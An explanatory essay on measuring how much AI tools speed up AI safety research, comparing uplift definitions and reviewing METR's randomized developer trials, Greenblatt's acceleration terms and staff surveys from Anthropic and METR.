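# How much current AI assistance speeds up AI safety research: the evidence and how to judge it

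## What safety research involves and what a claimed speedup can mean

AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems behave as intended and to find out whether they do. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intended), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and how it behaves). Safety researchers already use AI systems for part of this work, and some laboratories, funders and researchers plan for AI to do much more of it.

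In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that works on alignment as well as on deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that such plans come with the larger hope that AI systems able to build their own successors might also produce a breakthrough in safety.

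A plan of this kind needs an estimate of how much AI increases productivity. Suppose a research program would take a team thirty person-years without AI. If AI makes the team three times as productive, the program takes ten person-years. If the true factor is 1.2, it takes twenty-five. Published figures cover that whole range and more. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 in which AI tools slowed open-source programmers down by about 20% (as summarized by METR researcher Kwa, 2026). In contrast, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x for seven of METR's technical staff, on the tasks they gave to a coding agent in January 2026. AI improved a lot between those two dates, which accounts for some of the spread. Much of the rest probably comes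 from people using "productivity" to refer to different measurements.

### The work, and the part a coding agent does

*What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews with ten safety researchers from around 2022, describes the job before coding agents. The ten were not a random sample, and they spent their weeks very differently. Alex Turner, who had moved from theory to experiments, spent about six hours of an empirical day coding, one reading and one or two in conversation. On theory days, Turner split the time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half the working time in larger groups (meetings on research priorities, project discussions and reading groups). Dan Hendrycks did very little coding and managed other people who coded.

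Ethan Perez described projects that began with about a month of brainstorming, which meant reading, taking notes and talking to people. Implementation then took one to six months, and the final experiments and paper took about another month. Implementation therefore took roughly a third to three quarters of a project, and it involved a lot besides coding, including waiting for experiments to run, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

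In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide AI research, including safety research, into stages, and the evidence that AI helps is stronger for some stages than others. AI has made its clearest gains in coding, which they place under designing experiments. They cite an early experiment on choosing research ideas, in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. AI also helps with analysis by drawing charts and spotting patterns across runs. They found little data on whether AI can monitor a large training run and fix problems.

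A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. Two examples are Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex. A researcher might ask an agent for a new test of a model's honesty. The agent reads the project's files, drafts a plan, then writes the code and runs it. If the code fails, the agent traces the error and tries again. The researcher then approves the result, asks for changes or gives up on it. One person can run several agents at once. The METR staff member with the largest time savings averaged more than two main agents running at a time.

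A speedup in coding therefore helps some safety researchers much more than others. Someone like Turner could gain a great deal from a coding agent on a day of empirical work, but would gain little from it on a day of theory.

### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises a person's or a group's productivity, so 1x means no gain. In a May 2026 note, METR splits uplift into three quantities, because AI speeds up some tasks more than others and people respond by changing which tasks they do.

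Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster AI makes the mix of work a person did before it was available. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the person's current mix of work would take without AI. Value uplift compares the value of everything the person produces in the same amount of working time before and after AI, when they are free to change their mix of work.

Suppose a task takes *t* hours without AI and *s* hours with it, and a person does it *a* times before AI arrives and *b* times after. Summed over all tasks, uplift on old tasks is Σ*ta* ÷ Σ*sa*, and uplift on new tasks is Σ*tb* ÷ Σ*sb*. If *u* is the value of a set of finished tasks, value uplift is *u*(*b*) ÷ *u*(*a*).

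METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

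The old mix of four documents and four pull requests took eight hours without AI. With AI, the documents take four hours and the pull requests take two, for a total of six. The speedup is 8/6, or about 1.33, which is an uplift of 33% on old tasks.

The new mix, four and eight, takes eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it. Twelve divided by eight is 1.5, so the uplift on new tasks is 50%.

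Measuring value requires a rule for what the output is worth. METR takes the square root of documents times pull requests, so each extra pull request adds less value unless the number of documents also grows. Before AI, the day's value is √(4 × 4) = 4. With AI, it is √(4 × 8) = 5.66, an increase of 41%.

Value uplift falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks, and the example shows why. With AI, the engineer could have kept to equal numbers of each and finished 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests in the eight hours. That is a gain of 33%, the old-task figure. The engineer chose four documents and eight pull requests because that mix is worth more, so value uplift must be at least as large as uplift on old tasks. Without AI, the same mix would take twelve hours, but the engineer could produce the same value of 5.66 in 11.3 hours by making 5.66 of each. The new-task figure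 is too high because it uses the time the engineer would need, without AI, for a mix of work that only makes sense with AI.

The gap between the measures widens quickly. In METR's second case, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Under the same rule for value, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four of each. Uplift is now 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks, and all three figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool.

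Under this rule for value, each of the three measures is an average of the speedup on documents, which is 1, and the speedup on pull requests. The measure for old tasks is the harmonic mean, the one for value is the geometric mean, and the one for new tasks is the arithmetic mean. This makes it easy to extend the example to a twentyfold speedup on pull requests, which people report for some kinds of code.

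| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |

Uplift on old tasks stays below 2x in this example no matter how fast pull requests become, because documents took up half of the old day and get no faster. Uplift on new tasks can grow without limit. An engineer in the last row could truthfully report a tenfold speedup while producing only about four and a half times as much value as before.

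Survey answers show a gap in the same direction. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. These are people's impressions and may be inaccurate, but the same people gave both estimates.

### Cadillac tasks, and when the ordering fails

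The widest gaps come from work that people take up only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work a Cadillac task when its value is small relative to the time it used to take. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's note, gives an example from one author's life. The author began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already made apps easier to build, but it still hadn't seemed worth the effort. Cutting months of work to minutes feels like an enormous gain, but the author had built almost no apps before, which is evidence that they were never worth much to the author compared with the effort they took.

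In a case like that, uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor, because the task makes up much of the new mix but almost none of the old one.

Kwa lists some of research's own Cadillac tasks from METR, including a tool that maps the dependencies within a project, a web page for viewing long agent runs, and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The sanity check may well be worth doing, but counting the days an analyst would have needed for it as days of progress overstates its value. Kwa also estimates a minimum value for such work. Most people at METR get less than a 25x speedup on it, and if they choose sensibly, an hour spent this way must be worth at least as much to them as an hour of their core work. The extra code is therefore worth at least one twenty-fifth as much as ordinary code, per hour it would have taken to write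 by hand.

AI also lets people do some new tasks that they lacked the skill to do at all, and a few of those may matter a great deal. The question "How long would this have taken you without AI?" has no sensible answer for such tasks.

The ordering of the three measures depends on assumptions. Cunningham and Whitfill prove it for a person who has a fixed amount of time, allocates it to get the most value, and values output so that doubling every task doubles the total. The result is an old theorem about price indices, with hours in place of prices. The weakest assumption is that people allocate their time well. METR acknowledges in its note that people act on the speedup they perceive, which may differ from the real one. They may also spend time on AI now because they expect the practice to pay off later, and employers find it hard to set incentives that make people maximize their productivity.

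A small change to the first example can change the order of the three measures. Suppose the engineer enjoys drafting documents with AI, wrongly believes it saves time, and ends up spending six hours a day on documents and two on pull requests. The engineer now produces six documents and four pull requests a day. That would take ten hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 1.25x. Uplift on old tasks is still 1.33x. Value rises from 4 to √24, or about 4.9, so its uplift is 1.22x, the lowest of the three.

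Misjudgment on this scale is quite possible. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed programmers down, but they believed it had sped them up. Even before coding agents existed, Ondrej Bajgar, one of the safety researchers interviewed around 2022, warned that writing code can feel fun and productive even when it is of little use. Where researchers are new to a tool, or simply like it, the old-task figure is no longer a safe lower bound on the gain in value.

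### From one researcher to a whole organization

Plans usually concern a team or a company, and people use a second set of terms for speedups at that level. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, set them out in April 2026 in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He was responding to Anthropic, which had reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview without making clear what the figure meant. Greenblatt distinguishes four things that such a figure might mean.

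Serial labor acceleration compares the company's actual situation with a hypothetical one in which it has no AI but everyone does everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. It is the value of X at which the company would be indifferent between the two. This is close to value uplift, since it measures the overall value of working with AI after people have adapted to it.

Parallel labor acceleration compares AI assistance to having more staff rather than faster staff. The company grows by a factor of X, again without AI, and the new people match the existing staff in their spread of skills and knowledge of the company. Greenblatt considers a given X worth much less here than in the serial case. Ten people have to coordinate, and they cannot do the second step of an argument before somebody has finished the first. The same AI tools should therefore score higher on the parallel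 scale than on the serial one. METR's survey included a question of each kind, and its designers expected higher numbers on the parallel question, about how many copies of themselves respondents would need. The answers were not clearly higher, which suggests that respondents have trouble distinguishing the two ideas.

Current work acceleration is how many times as long last week's work would have taken without AI. It is uplift on new tasks, applied to a company, and it has the same upward bias.

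Another measure is the fraction of work that AI does, such as the share of lines of code it writes. Greenblatt rates a 90% share as far below a tenfold serial acceleration, which is the figure you would get by assuming that people now do only a tenth of the work. People still spend time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear whether that time counts as part of their share or the AI's.

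Greenblatt's guesses about OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of April 2026, in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), show how widely these readings can differ. Greenblatt guesses that engineers there might say their current work would take 3x to 20x longer without AI, but puts the serial acceleration of their engineering at about 1.6x and the speedup of AI progress as a whole at 1.15x to 1.2x. The post doesn't argue for these figures, so the exact values deserve little weight. But if they are roughly right, a reader who mistook the first figure for the last would overestimate the speedup of AI progress by a factor of about 2.5 to 17.

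Measures of uplift and labor acceleration concern what people get done, but that last quantity, how much faster results arrive, also depends on the computing power available for experiments. In the interviews, Perez's favorite rhythm was to implement an idea during the day, run it overnight and look at the results the next morning. An agent that cuts the day's coding to an hour doesn't shorten the overnight run. The researcher can use the spare hours to prepare more experiments, but then needs more machines to run them on. In Greenblatt's account, progress goes X times faster if staff work X times faster and the computing power for experiments also grows by a factor of X. With faster staff alone, the gain is smaller. How much smaller will depend on the kind of safety research, since theorists need no machines while teams that train models need a great many.

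### Three questions for any figure

A speedup figure's meaning depends on whose work it describes. Most of the strong evidence is about software developers or AI company staff as a whole, and Chan and colleagues found little data on whether safety teams gain more or less from AI than other teams do. Even a figure from inside a safety organization may cover only some of its staff's working hours. METR's transcripts contain only the work that seven people chose to give to Claude Code, presumably work where they expected it to help. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding, with a 4x time saving, and four hours in meetings. Over the whole day, the time saving is 2.5x.

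The 2.5x in that illustration is uplift on new tasks. If the researcher divided the day the same way before coding agents existed, uplift on old tasks is only 1.6x, and the gain in value is 2x under the square-root rule. The wording of the original question usually shows which measure a reported figure uses. Asking how long these tasks would have taken without AI gives a speed figure, while asking how long it would have taken to produce equally valuable work gives a value figure. If the question is unpublished, as with Anthropic's fourfold gain, readers can't tell which measure the number uses.

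The size of a claimed speedup depends on the baseline. METR's transcript analysis compared its staff's time with that of a generic experienced engineer. People mostly do tasks they specialize in, and would have been faster than that engineer even without AI, so the analysis overstates the savings. The baseline matters even more when a figure is used in a plan, because nearly all of these measures compare AI with no AI, but a safety team planning today already uses AI. If the team now gets a value uplift of 1.5x and its leaders expect 3x in two years, they are expecting its output to double from today's level. Multiplying today's output by three would count the present gain twice.

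## Reading the randomized trials

Measuring uplift requires estimating how the same work would have gone without AI. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is easy but can mislead. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists and found that those who regularly used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. The agents may have caused some of that difference, but early adopters may have been writing more papers all along, and a survey can't separate the two explanations. Comparing a researcher's AI-assisted tasks with the same researcher's unassisted ones has a similar problem, because people use AI where they expect it to help.

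A randomized trial might use a coin flip to decide which tasks a person may use AI on. The two sets of tasks should then be equally hard on average, so a consistent difference in time must come from the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways such a trial can go wrong. People may drop out, use AI when they aren't supposed to, or get a different model halfway through. Even a well-run trial only measures the effect for the people, tasks and AI systems in it.

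### METR's early-2025 trial

The slowdown of about 20% mentioned earlier comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact figure as 19%. METR recruited sixteen programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code.

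Each developer listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they were free to use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's usual review and logged their hours, including time spent on corrections after the review.

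The developers in METR's trial wrote their task lists before the coin flip, and METR measured how long those tasks took. This matters because some earlier trials counted pull requests or commits (saved changes to the code) instead. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example if developers split the same job into smaller pieces.

The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

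log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time it would take without AI, and *A* is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. For tasks with the same forecast, e^β is the ratio of the time with AI to the time without. It came out at 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is an uplift of 0.84x. The forecasts make a real difference here. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, because the coin flips happened to assign AI to slightly harder tasks.

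The estimate measures the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In about one in six of the AI-allowed recordings that METR labeled in detail, the developer never prompted a model.

### What the developers believed

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected.

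The developers believed afterward that their uplift had been 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x. They overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, with a range of 1.3 to 1.7 based on the confidence interval. I wouldn't divide every self-reported speedup by 1.5, since this number comes from sixteen people and one generation of tools. But the error was large enough that they mistook a slowdown for a speedup, even after many hours of using the tools.

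The participants' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time a task took.

One participant's later account helps explain the mistake. The participant, the only active maintainer of a project that rebuilds much of a web browser in JavaScript, said that getting an agent to write lots of similar tests felt like a game and was more engaging than typing them out, but didn't think it was faster. The agent kept breaking the project's conventions, so the participant had to constantly check its work and refine the prompt. Some other developers also told METR that AI made the work feel easier, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have had good reasons to keep using it even if it didn't save them time.

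*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants and developer productivity, found the same gap. Results based on developers' opinions were mostly positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests gave many more neutral and negative results.

### Explanations and objections

Becker and colleagues considered twenty possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well. The projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that maintainers pick up over years, such as which line has to stay because older software depends on it.

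The recordings and usage data fit this account. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. When they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. However, the trial was too small to compare subgroups with any confidence, so the evidence for each separate explanation is weak.

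The developers' inexperience with the tools may not explain much of the slowdown. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster with AI, so the skill may take longer to learn than most participants had, but this is a single person. The browser project's maintainer was new to agents and still doubted that inexperience explained much, because this way of working wasn't hard to learn.

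Some evidence from newer tools points the other way. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a study of robotics developers in industry, inexperience with agents was a major factor in the results. Between the study's two "focus days", code written with agents partly caught up with code written without AI in quality and readability, though it still worked less well. So I think the learning objection is still open, particularly for people who now manage several agents at once.

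The developers' familiarity with old, complicated code is a better reason for caution, because it limits who the result applies to, though it doesn't make the result wrong. METR's developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Trials in other settings had found gains. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, where developers with AI completed 26% more tasks and the less experienced gained the most. In another trial, developers finished a small, self-contained JavaScript task 56% faster. Becker and colleagues accept that AI may substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

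In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, another participant reports holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also left out because they were harder to define for the study, even though AI might have helped more with them.

Most of METR's other checks supported its result. METR found three cases of developers using AI in 54 labeled recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. Excluding developers who left assigned tasks unfinished gives a slowdown of 21%. Measuring time from the recordings rather than from the developers' own logs changes the estimate by about one percentage point. The AI tools of early 2025 probably did slow these developers down on these tasks. METR described the result as a snapshot of AI at that time in one setting.

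### METR's late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents were coming into wider use. METR (2026) released the results in February and warned that the data were unreliable. Ten of the original sixteen developers took part again, and another 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The data covered more than 800 tasks by these 57 developers in 143 repositories (collections of code).

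| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both later intervals include no effect, and even a small slowdown. AI may well have gone from slowing these developers down to speeding them up, but the first two rows aren't enough to show it, because six of the sixteen developers are missing from the second row and may be unlike the ten who came back. The third row doesn't quite fit METR's explanation of the first trial. If large, mature projects caused the slowdown, the new developers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain is smaller. The intervals overlap so much that this difference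 could easily be chance.

METR's biggest problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their tasks without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse. The trial therefore missed some of the developers who expected the most from AI.

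Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty by hand.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. The developer also has a twenty-hour task that an agent can finish in two hours. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 18.2 hours with it, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial compares 18 hours with 16.2 and measures an uplift of only 1.1x. METR points out that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. I don't find that very reassuring, because withholding one task in ten hides most of the gain in this example.

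Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks make working by hand look faster than it is. Hours also became harder to log because developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran, so it wasn't clear how much of that time belonged to the first task. Some said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote.

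### Why the true gain is probably larger

Since the missing people and tasks are mostly those with high expected gains, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the effect for these developers. Based on conversations with participants, METR also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

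I think METR is probably right about the direction, but I have two reservations. Developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to help a lot, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. The withheld tasks may also be worth less than the time they would take by hand. If the developer in the example would never have spent twenty hours on the long task by hand, the 2.1x is uplift on new tasks, and the gain in value is smaller. Some participants told METR that they now choose different kinds of work to suit the agents' strengths.

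*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the data METR released, helps address the first reservation. It found that AI reduced time by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So the developers seem to have had some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudged how much. That makes it more plausible that the withheld tasks had larger gains too. However, the difference is small, and TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it made the contrast bigger.

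The effect of AI also varied between developers. In a model that allows each person a separate effect, the average was a 7% reduction in time and the largest individual effect was a 25% reduction. TFD also makes a rough correction for selection, which assumes that half of all developers and tasks are missing and that the missing ones resemble the high end of the sample. This gives a reduction of about 20%, or an uplift of 1.25x. The assumptions were deliberately chosen to favor high values, so TFD doesn't present this figure as a best guess. The true figure could still be higher, because the correction uses only effects seen in the sample and can't account for larger ones, such as the 90% reduction when AI cuts a task from twenty hours to two.

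### Trials with researchers as subjects

Very few randomized trials have studied research work, and none of those described here used safety researchers. The closest is in Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Random assignment determined who attempted which paper, and whether they worked by hand or with Codex running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. There were 25 sessions of each kind, each limited to three hours.

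The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as the agent sessions. The true ratio is probably higher, because five manual sessions hit the time limit and none of the agent sessions did. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, the agent did everything once the person had started it, so the person could have done something else. The saving in the researcher's own time may therefore be well above 2.11x.

This result fits METR's explanation of its first trial. The participants were working with strangers' code, and they rated the agent most useful for setting up software and running existing programs. Safety researchers do this kind of work when they build on a published experiment, but it is only part of their job. The five participants also co-wrote the paper and knew which condition they were in. The study had no independent answer key, so Nadgir and colleagues couldn't assess whether the reproductions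 were correct.

A much larger trial measured how often authors revised their papers, which is a less direct measure of productivity. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) randomly chose half of about 31,000 preprints from 2024 to receive AI-written feedback. Authors who got feedback posted 12.55% more revisions in the following month, or one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was clearest among early-career authors and those outside English-speaking countries, while for more established researchers Wang and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero. The trial shows that AI feedback can prompt some people to revise a paper, but it doesn't show that they finish research sooner.

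Two trials tested what people understand after AI has helped them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half worked with an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They also lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the game without the agent. In Anthropic's trial, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI finished only slightly faster, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

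Loss of understanding could harm research, because a researcher who doesn't know how an experiment's code works may miss the bug that produced an exciting result. Neither trial tested this directly, and the students' agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

Some other studies of researchers have no randomized comparison, so they can't establish how large the gain is. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes twelve researchers working with AI in a 100-minute session, with no comparison group working without AI. In *Dr. Claw* (2026), seven PhD researchers in AI tested a workspace for AI-assisted research while the software logged their time. They reported from memory how long such work had taken without AI, and METR's first trial makes it hard to put much trust in such estimates.

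The most relevant trial may be a randomized experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. It is part of a larger study that the social scientists in Anthropic's survey had signed up for. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it would publish the results later, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. Only 20% of those surveyed used coding agents regularly, so people willing to work without one should be easier to find than they were for METR. The survey also hints at what to look for in the results, since agent users started more projects and posted more working papers but didn't submit more papers to journals.

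### What carries over to safety research

METR's first trial suggests that feeling faster is poor evidence of being faster, even for experts who use the tools for hours. The 19% slowdown it measured is weak evidence about safety work today, because AI has improved a great deal since early 2025 and a safety researcher's code is often newer and smaller than a ten-year-old project with a million lines. For the same reasons, I expect coding gains in safety research to be larger than METR measured in either trial, though no randomized trial of safety researchers has tested this.

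The software trials are less useful for judging the rest of the job. Their tasks started with a clear request and usually ended when an experienced maintainer accepted the code. A safety experiment may have no such check. It can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, so a trial that only timed how quickly researchers got results could count a quick mistake as a gain. METR's tasks also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. We have even less reason to apply the figures to choosing a research question or deciding whether a result is convincing.

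METR has proposed several ways to get better data. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people agree to work without AI and stick to it. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, as Nadgir and colleagues did, so that participants can't hold back the ones where AI helps most, but the work would be less realistic because the experimenters choose it. A third option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and an effect would be harder to detect.

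METR's other proposals don't involve random assignment. It plans to test what agents can do alone, ask better survey questions and collect more data on how people use AI, as it did when it analyzed its own staff's transcripts.

A safety organization could run a fixed-task trial on its own staff, but it would need a lot of tasks. METR's first trial had 246, and its confidence interval still ran from 2% to 39%. If the organization's tasks varied as much and it could manage only 60, the interval would be about twice as wide on a logarithmic scale. An estimated speedup of 1.3x would then have an interval of about 0.95x to 1.8x. That would rule out a threefold speedup on those tasks, but it wouldn't distinguish 1.2x from 1.5x.

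## Reading surveys in which researchers estimate their own speedup

A survey is much cheaper than a randomized trial, and it can cover parts of the job that trials leave out, such as planning and writing. It may also be the only source of speedup estimates for a model that a company is still using only internally. However, people may misjudge their own gains, as they did in METR's first trial.

Surveys have tended to find larger gains than field experiments. METR notes this in the write-up of its 2026 survey, but finds the two kinds of estimate hard to compare because, apart from METR's own trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI was better. METR knows of only one study that collected both estimates and measurements from the same people, its own early-2025 trial. Self-reports are probably too high,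 but nobody has good evidence of how much too high they are today.

### Anthropic's early staff surveys

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. It recruited them through internal channels and by contacting people directly. On average, they reported using Claude for 59% of their daily work and getting a 50% productivity gain from it. They recalled using it for 28% of their daily work a year earlier, with a 20% gain. About one in seven said that Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

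The survey also covered time and output separately for each kind of task. In almost every category, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more on average. These averages include some people who spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude. Some of them had to clean up its code or work out how code they hadn't written worked, while others tested more thoroughly or worked on problems they would once have given up on. People reported the smallest gains for design and planning, which suggests that a safety researcher who spends most of the week deciding what to test would gain less than the average.

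Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have happened without Claude. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. This is task substitution, or shifting one's time toward tasks that take less time with AI.

As a rough calculation, if Claude assists 59% of all work and 27% of the assisted work is new, new work makes up about 16% of the total. If total output has risen by 50%, output of the older kinds of work has risen by only about 26% (1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26). The gain in value would then be about 26% if the new work were worthless and 50% if it were worth as much as the rest. This assumes that people meant the same thing by "work" in each answer, which they may not have.

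Anthropic acknowledged that the developers in METR's study had overestimated their gains, but suggested that its own staff may have learned which tasks to give to Claude. The staff said they avoided using it in the conditions METR had linked to slowdowns, such as work that depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge. They may well have chosen sensibly, but METR's developers were also free not to use AI on any given task, and they still misjudged where it helped.

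Anthropic also polled staff for some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of new models. According to METR, the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. A comment under Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's productivity claims quotes the results for Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026. Sixteen people estimated productivity gains of 30% to 700% (an uplift of 1.3x to 8x), with a median of 100% (2x) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5x).

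With sixteen people, one answer can change the result a lot. If only one person gave the 700% answer, leaving it out would lower the mean gain from 152% to about 115%. The answers vary so much that a sample this small gives a typical value only to within about 30% in either direction, even if everyone judges their own gain perfectly.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's early-2026 survey of 349 technical workers is larger and has more careful questions. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, respondents had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. METR recruited them through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's contacts and social media, and paid about 70% of them.

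Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People who answer a long survey about AI may have unusual views on it or have thought about it more than most. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. Respondents reported larger gains if they used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups, so the results are probably higher than they would be for technical workers in general. None of the figures are for safety researchers as a group, although METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it looked at.

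METR asked people about value in three ways: how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Those are gains of 40% and 100%, so the same people reported a median gain two and a half times as large when the wording changed.

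METR intended the questions about months and fractions to be equivalent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI should also say they would have produced half the value in one month. The answers didn't match that well, which surprised METR. People also disagreed about which version was easiest to understand, but using each person's preferred question gave similar results overall.

METR expected task substitution to make the median for speed, 3x, higher than the medians for value, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a small website with AI. If the site would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without AI (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), so the academic could report a speedup of about 4x even if AI did nothing for the other nine-tenths of the week.

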